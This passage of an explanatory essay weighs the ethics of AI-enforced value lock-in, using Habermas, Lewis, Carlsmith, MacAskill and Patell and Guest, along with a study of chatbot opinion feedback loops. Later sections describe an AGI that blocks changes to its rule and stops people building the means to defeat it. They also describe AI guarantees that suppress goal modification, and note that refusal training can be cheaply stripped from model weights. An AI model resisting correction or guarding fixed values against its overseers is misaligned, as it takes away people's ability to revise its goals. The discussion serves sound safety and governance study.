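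If the founders happen to be right, the objection that they made a mistake fails, but the consent objection remains. Suppose that a constitution fixes how much weight the law gives to animal suffering, and that the founders have chosen exactly the correct weight. People born later must still live by a judgement that they did not make and cannot reopen.

People can also lock in values without raising the consent objection. MacAskill describes a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could ever shake his faith. The zealot may have made a terrible mistake, but he made the choice only for himself. The objection would arise only if he did the same to his children.

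Someone who worries only about error could accept lock-in after a period of reflection long enough to remove most of the doubt, but someone who worries about consent could not, because people born later would have had no more say than if the decision had been rushed. They would need some way to change the result.

A defender of lock-in might reply that this difference disappears if the values are correct, because perhaps every well-informed person would then accept them and the founders could presume consent. Habermas could answer that confidence in one's own values is not a good reason to presume someone else's consent. This answer is convincing as long as the founders might be wrong or cannot show that they are right. It is weaker if the values really are correct, because later people could use their freedom to replace them with worse ones. The consent objection therefore also needs the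 claim that it matters whether people can judge their values for themselves, even at the risk of getting them wrong.

### Whether a worldwide vote would be enough

Suppose everyone alive votes on the constitution before the AGI begins to enforce it. The ballot is free, the voters are well informed, and a large majority approves. This would answer one of Lewis's fears, that a few hundred people might rule billions, but the people born afterwards would still have had no vote.

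Habermas denied that a democratic vote could justify genetic enhancement, because the necessary consensus would be "either too strong or too weak". His argument can be extended to AI, though he did not extend it himself. A vote to enforce one idea of the good life permanently would be too strong, because it would override today's dissenters and everyone born later. A vote that let a government lock in values it chose would be too weak, because the government would still have to justify its choice to the people it bound.

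Only a small share of those people could take part. A rough estimate of that share assumes a constant 130 million births a year and 8 billion voters, which generously counts everyone alive, including babies.

| How long the constitution lasts | People born under it | Voters as a share of everyone bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 13 billion | 38% |
| 10,000 years | 1.3 trillion | 0.6% |
| 1 million years | 130 trillion | 0.006% |

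On these assumptions, the people born under the constitution would outnumber the original voters after about 62 years. The birth rate will change, but at any plausible rate the voters would be a small minority over 10,000 years. Lewis made the same point when he called even the dominant generation he imagined "an infinitesimal minority of the species".

The low share of voters becomes a serious objection when nobody born later can change the decision. The Americans who ratified the US Constitution were also a small minority of all the people who have lived under it, but later Americans could amend it and have done so many times.

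Another possibility is to appoint people to vote on behalf of future generations. Supporters argue that this protects future people's rights and makes present decisions more legitimate. According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, philosophers question whether this is representation, because future people can neither appoint their representatives nor hold them to account. In ordinary politics the next generation can often correct a representative's mistake, but it could not reverse a vote for permanent lock-in. The remaining option is to let each generation vote again. This would meet the consent objection, but only the voting procedure would be permanent, and the values would stay open to change.

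## The defence of shaping the future, and the points in dispute

Even if every generation could revise its values, the previous generation would still influence them. C. S. Lewis thought that people who deliberately shaped their descendants' values, with no objective morality to guide them, would be tyrants. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith replies that this defines tyranny far too broadly.

### Carlsmith's reply to Lewis

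Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. A bystander can divert the boulder to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to exist. Choosing Bob is different from breaking into a living Alice's house at night and rewiring her brain, because an Alice who was never created has no wishes to override.

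Carlsmith imagines Bob with one of Lewis's wonderful machines, which can make either joy or paperclips. Bob's creator knows in advance that he will choose joy. Even so, Bob can think for as long as he likes, and nothing stops him from making paperclips. He makes joy because he loves it. Carlsmith also asks readers to imagine learning that a powerful being created them because they would pursue the goals they now have. They could still quit their jobs or join the circus, since their minds and circumstances are the same as before. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. If such causes destroyed freedom, people who got their values by chance would not be free either.

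Carlsmith also does not think that standing back is automatically more legitimate. If one group declines to influence future values, other groups or natural forces will influence them instead. Those other groups have no special claim to that power, and nature can do great harm, as it did with smallpox. He grants that nature can be less frightening than a Stalin and that only an agent can dominate, but he does not conclude that people should always leave the future to nature.

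This is a good answer to Lewis's claim about freedom, but it does not answer much of Habermas's objection. Habermas describes the genetic designer as a "co-player" in the edited person's life who never appears as an opponent. That could be true even if the edited person were as free as Bob. The argument also does not justify an AGI that enforces a state religion. Carlsmith distinguishes creating a person who will choose a certain way from constraining that person's choice. A woman who rejects the religion but has to live under it is constrained. Her situation would resemble Bob's only if his machine would not make paperclips.

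Carlsmith accepts that someone could tyrannise the future without rewiring anybody. A dictator, for example, might fill it with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. Carlsmith also thinks rewiring is sometimes justified. If a Nazi were about to kill five children, he would allow someone to shoot the Nazi with a dart that permanently made him kind. He would object to using the dart on a peaceful neighbour who collects paperclips, because a difference in values doesn't justify it as a planned murder does. He adds that current methods of training AI may be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob, because developers keep adjusting a system that may already have values of its own.

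He notes that the same questions arise as parents become more able to choose traits such as empathy and patience for their children. Creators of artificial minds have much less established ethical practice to rely on than parents do. They may also misjudge what they would value after more thought, and they cannot undo the creation of a new mind. Carlsmith therefore wants civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term future, and he wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. He thinks people will be nowhere near ready for such a choice, even with help from very capable AI. His essay defends some influence over future values but does not support locking them in soon.

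### Stability that protects later people

Some things may be worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run, and that people might want to secure basic human rights for good. Without this protection, a later regime could lock in bad values. They suggest an institution that would resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People alive today may also need more stability, because AGI could speed up technological and social change so much that they would live through great turmoil in a single year.

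An institution could protect a religion with much the same technology as it might use to protect elections, and a proposal for preventing war has a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it succeeded, the rivals would have less reason to attack first. One option is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the threat difficult or impossible to carry out later. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help destroy another state, whoever gave the order. But those systems would probably help to build their successors, so each would also have to refuse to build any successor without the same guarantee. The guarantee would then pass from one generation of AI to the next, much as a heritable edit passes down a family.

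Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult and risky. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, let alone make a refusal persist through many generations of systems. The attempt would probably also suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. But Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need reassurance only until the balance of power changes. A temporary guarantee might therefore prevent a war without binding people centuries later.

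### Complaints from people who would not otherwise exist

A constitution that lasts for centuries affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the non-identity problem arises here too. The woman who rejects the state religion three hundred years later probably cannot say that its founders left her worse off. Carlsmith uses the same point when he says that influencing future generations almost always means creating Bob instead of Alice.

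But she can still complain about how the AGI treats her now. A man whose enslaved parents met on a plantation may owe his existence to slavery, but anyone who keeps him enslaved still wrongs him. Likewise, the AGI overrides the woman's wishes after she exists and has formed them, and the founders built it to do so.

The non-identity argument is stronger if the founders design her to be devout, because then she never has contrary wishes for them to override. This result is uncomfortable, since designing people seems to control them more completely than policing them does. One could avoid it by saying that the founders act wrongly even if they make no particular person worse off, for instance by claiming a power nobody should have. Carlsmith himself warns that it is hard to build a consistent ethics on the difference between changing people and creating them.

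None of this helps the founders answer people who are already alive. Dissenters and young children exist before the lock-in, so they can say that it made their lives worse. Altering their convictions would be like rewiring Alice. Finnveden and colleagues think new biotechnology could greatly extend human life, in which case some people might spend centuries under a constitution they had voted against.

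### Agreement that the regime produced

The dictator's loyal copies would presumably all vote for him. Parents and schools shape everyone's values to some extent, so if we discounted the copies' votes because the dictator shaped their values, we would have to disregard even Bob's satisfaction with his life.

A better test is whether those who approve could have disapproved. Bob loves joy and would object if his life were miserable, so his contentment is some evidence that his life is going well. The copies would approve of the regime whatever it did, so their approval is no evidence of how good it is. This test fits Habermas's account of agreement, which requires that people be able to say no and have good reasons for rejecting the objections raised. A unanimous vote does not meet that standard if nobody can object.

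Habermas also allows outsiders to object on behalf of someone whose designers have left her no basis for a complaint. When parents design a child, neighbours and teachers can object because they had no part in the plan. If a world government designed everyone, there would be no outsiders, so the objection would have to come beforehand, from people who could see what the government was planning. This is a good reason to preserve independent communities, although their members would also have been shaped by something and could also be wrong.

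### Lock-in that nobody intended

Lock-in might also happen without a dictator or a founding vote. Finnveden and colleagues think that values might stabilise by default if people stopped ageing, had already invented every major technology and could easily give AI systems any goal. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a group might secure its power before it makes its laws or values permanent. Society's course could then become irreversible before anyone had a plan to control the distant future.

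In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied one way such a process might begin. Chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, who may take the answers as independent confirmation. Companies then train new models on what people have written since. In this paper, lock-in means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, whether or not anyone enforces them.

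One mathematical model of AI lock-in has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as new evidence even though it partly reflects her own opinion. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the double counting compounds and the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A large population does not automatically cross this threshold, because people may give less weight to the opinion of a larger group.

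Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model and gave them opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played a trusted authority, which summarised the group's views and reported them back. On every topic, the group moved close to one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, began near the middle and ended at about 0.9.

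The evidence from real users is more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three model updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with a loss of variety in all six versions of the analysis, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused the drops and could not rule out every other explanation.

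These results are a reason to look for a feedback loop, but a narrower range of ideas is far from a belief that nobody can change. If such a loop did lead to lock-in, the consent objection would apply less directly, because Habermas objects to one person imposing intentions on another. Carlsmith also thinks shaping someone's values by accident seems much less tyrannical than doing it on purpose. However, Habermas holds people responsible for omissions once they have the power to act. If a company had good evidence that its chatbot was locking in its users' beliefs, and could prevent this but chose not to, it could no longer call the result an accident. The objection therefore covers negligence, but not a process that nobody could have foreseen.

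### How hard each change is to undo

A heritable edit is hard to undo for biological reasons. The person who carries it may have no safe way to remove it from her body, but the edit doesn't stop scientists from developing one. AI lock-in is hard to undo because an AGI built to protect a rule would try to stop anyone from changing it, even though the change itself might take only seconds in software. The AGI could also prevent people from developing the technology they would need to defeat it.

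Current AI systems could not defend a rule in this way. Patell and Guest note that users can often get models to behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. For now, then, people could probably remove an AI-enforced rule more easily than they could remove a genetic edit from a living person. That may change as the technology improves.

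### A slavery ban and a state religion

Suppose an AGI enforces either a ban on slavery or a state religion, and each law has two versions, one that nobody can ever change and one that a two-thirds vote can amend or repeal. Habermas did not discuss such laws, so applying his tests to them is a reconstruction. His four conditions were that someone else made the change, the affected person knows about it, she remains the same person, and she rejects it.

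| Law | Can the founders presume consent? | Does a later opponent meet the four conditions? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery ban, unamendable | Yes | Yes | The founders' definition of slavery is permanent |
| Slavery ban, amendable | Yes | Partly | A large majority could bring slavery back |
| State religion, unamendable | No | Yes | No later generation can abandon it |
| State religion, amendable | No | Partly | A majority can impose it on a minority |

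The four conditions do not distinguish between the unamendable law that imposes a religion and the one that bans slavery. An unbeliever knows that the founders imposed the religion, remains herself and rejects it. The same is true of a man who wants to own slaves and resents the ban. The conditions show that both have a grievance, but not whether it is justified.

Presumed consent does distinguish between them. Founders can reasonably assume that almost anyone would refuse to be enslaved, including the man who wants to own slaves. A ban on slavery takes from him only a power over other people that they would never agree to give him. The unbeliever wants to decide how to live her own life, and the founders cannot presume she would give that up. The ban also protects people's ability to contest other rules, which slavery would destroy. Founders in many earlier societies might have been just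 as confident in making slavery permanent, but they could not reasonably have presumed the consent of the people they enslaved.

In the case of the religion, later voters who could amend the law but keep it share responsibility for it with the founders. This is why, in the table, an opponent only partly meets the conditions. An unbeliever would still have a complaint against her contemporaries, since Habermas holds that a majority may not impose its cultural way of life on minorities. If the regime had designed nearly everyone to be devout, the right to amend the law would be worth very little.

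Allowing repeal of the slavery ban is dangerous because two thirds of voters could enslave the rest, who would then have no vote to reverse the decision. But if nobody could amend the ban, later people could not extend it, for example to artificial minds that the founders had regarded as tools. A better rule would let later generations widen the protection but not remove it. They would still need a way to decide what counts as widening it.

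### Proposals that keep revision possible

MacAskill wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state that puts it on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares society to a teenager who does not know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He distrusts attempts to design an ideal society, because past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time would not be enough when advanced AI raises many at once. A viatopia might have a very low risk of catastrophe, keep many futures possible and let better arguments win over time. MacAskill would also entrench these arrangements, making them difficult but not impossible to overturn.

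MacAskill suggests getting there in small steps. The leading country might pause development of the most advanced AI for a month, then decide whether it needed more time. A global convention might adopt a constitution for one year, then renegotiate it. A reader, Jacob Watts, commented that the second example could also describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year and then for longer. The risk is greatest if the people who gain power under one constitution control the talks about the next. One safeguard would be to have each constitution expire unless a new vote renewed it. Rueda and colleagues proposed similar expiry dates for laws on genome editing.

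AI companies face a similar question when they decide how far their models should accept human control. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). Another of its values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the previous one in both philosophy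 and practice.

A model that accepts correction is the opposite of one that protects a fixed guarantee through all its successors. People can change its values if they discover that they chose the wrong ones. But the people who control an obedient model could use it to build a system that later generations could not correct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands. Yet OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models. Whether later generations can revise those choices will depend partly on who can overrule the company.
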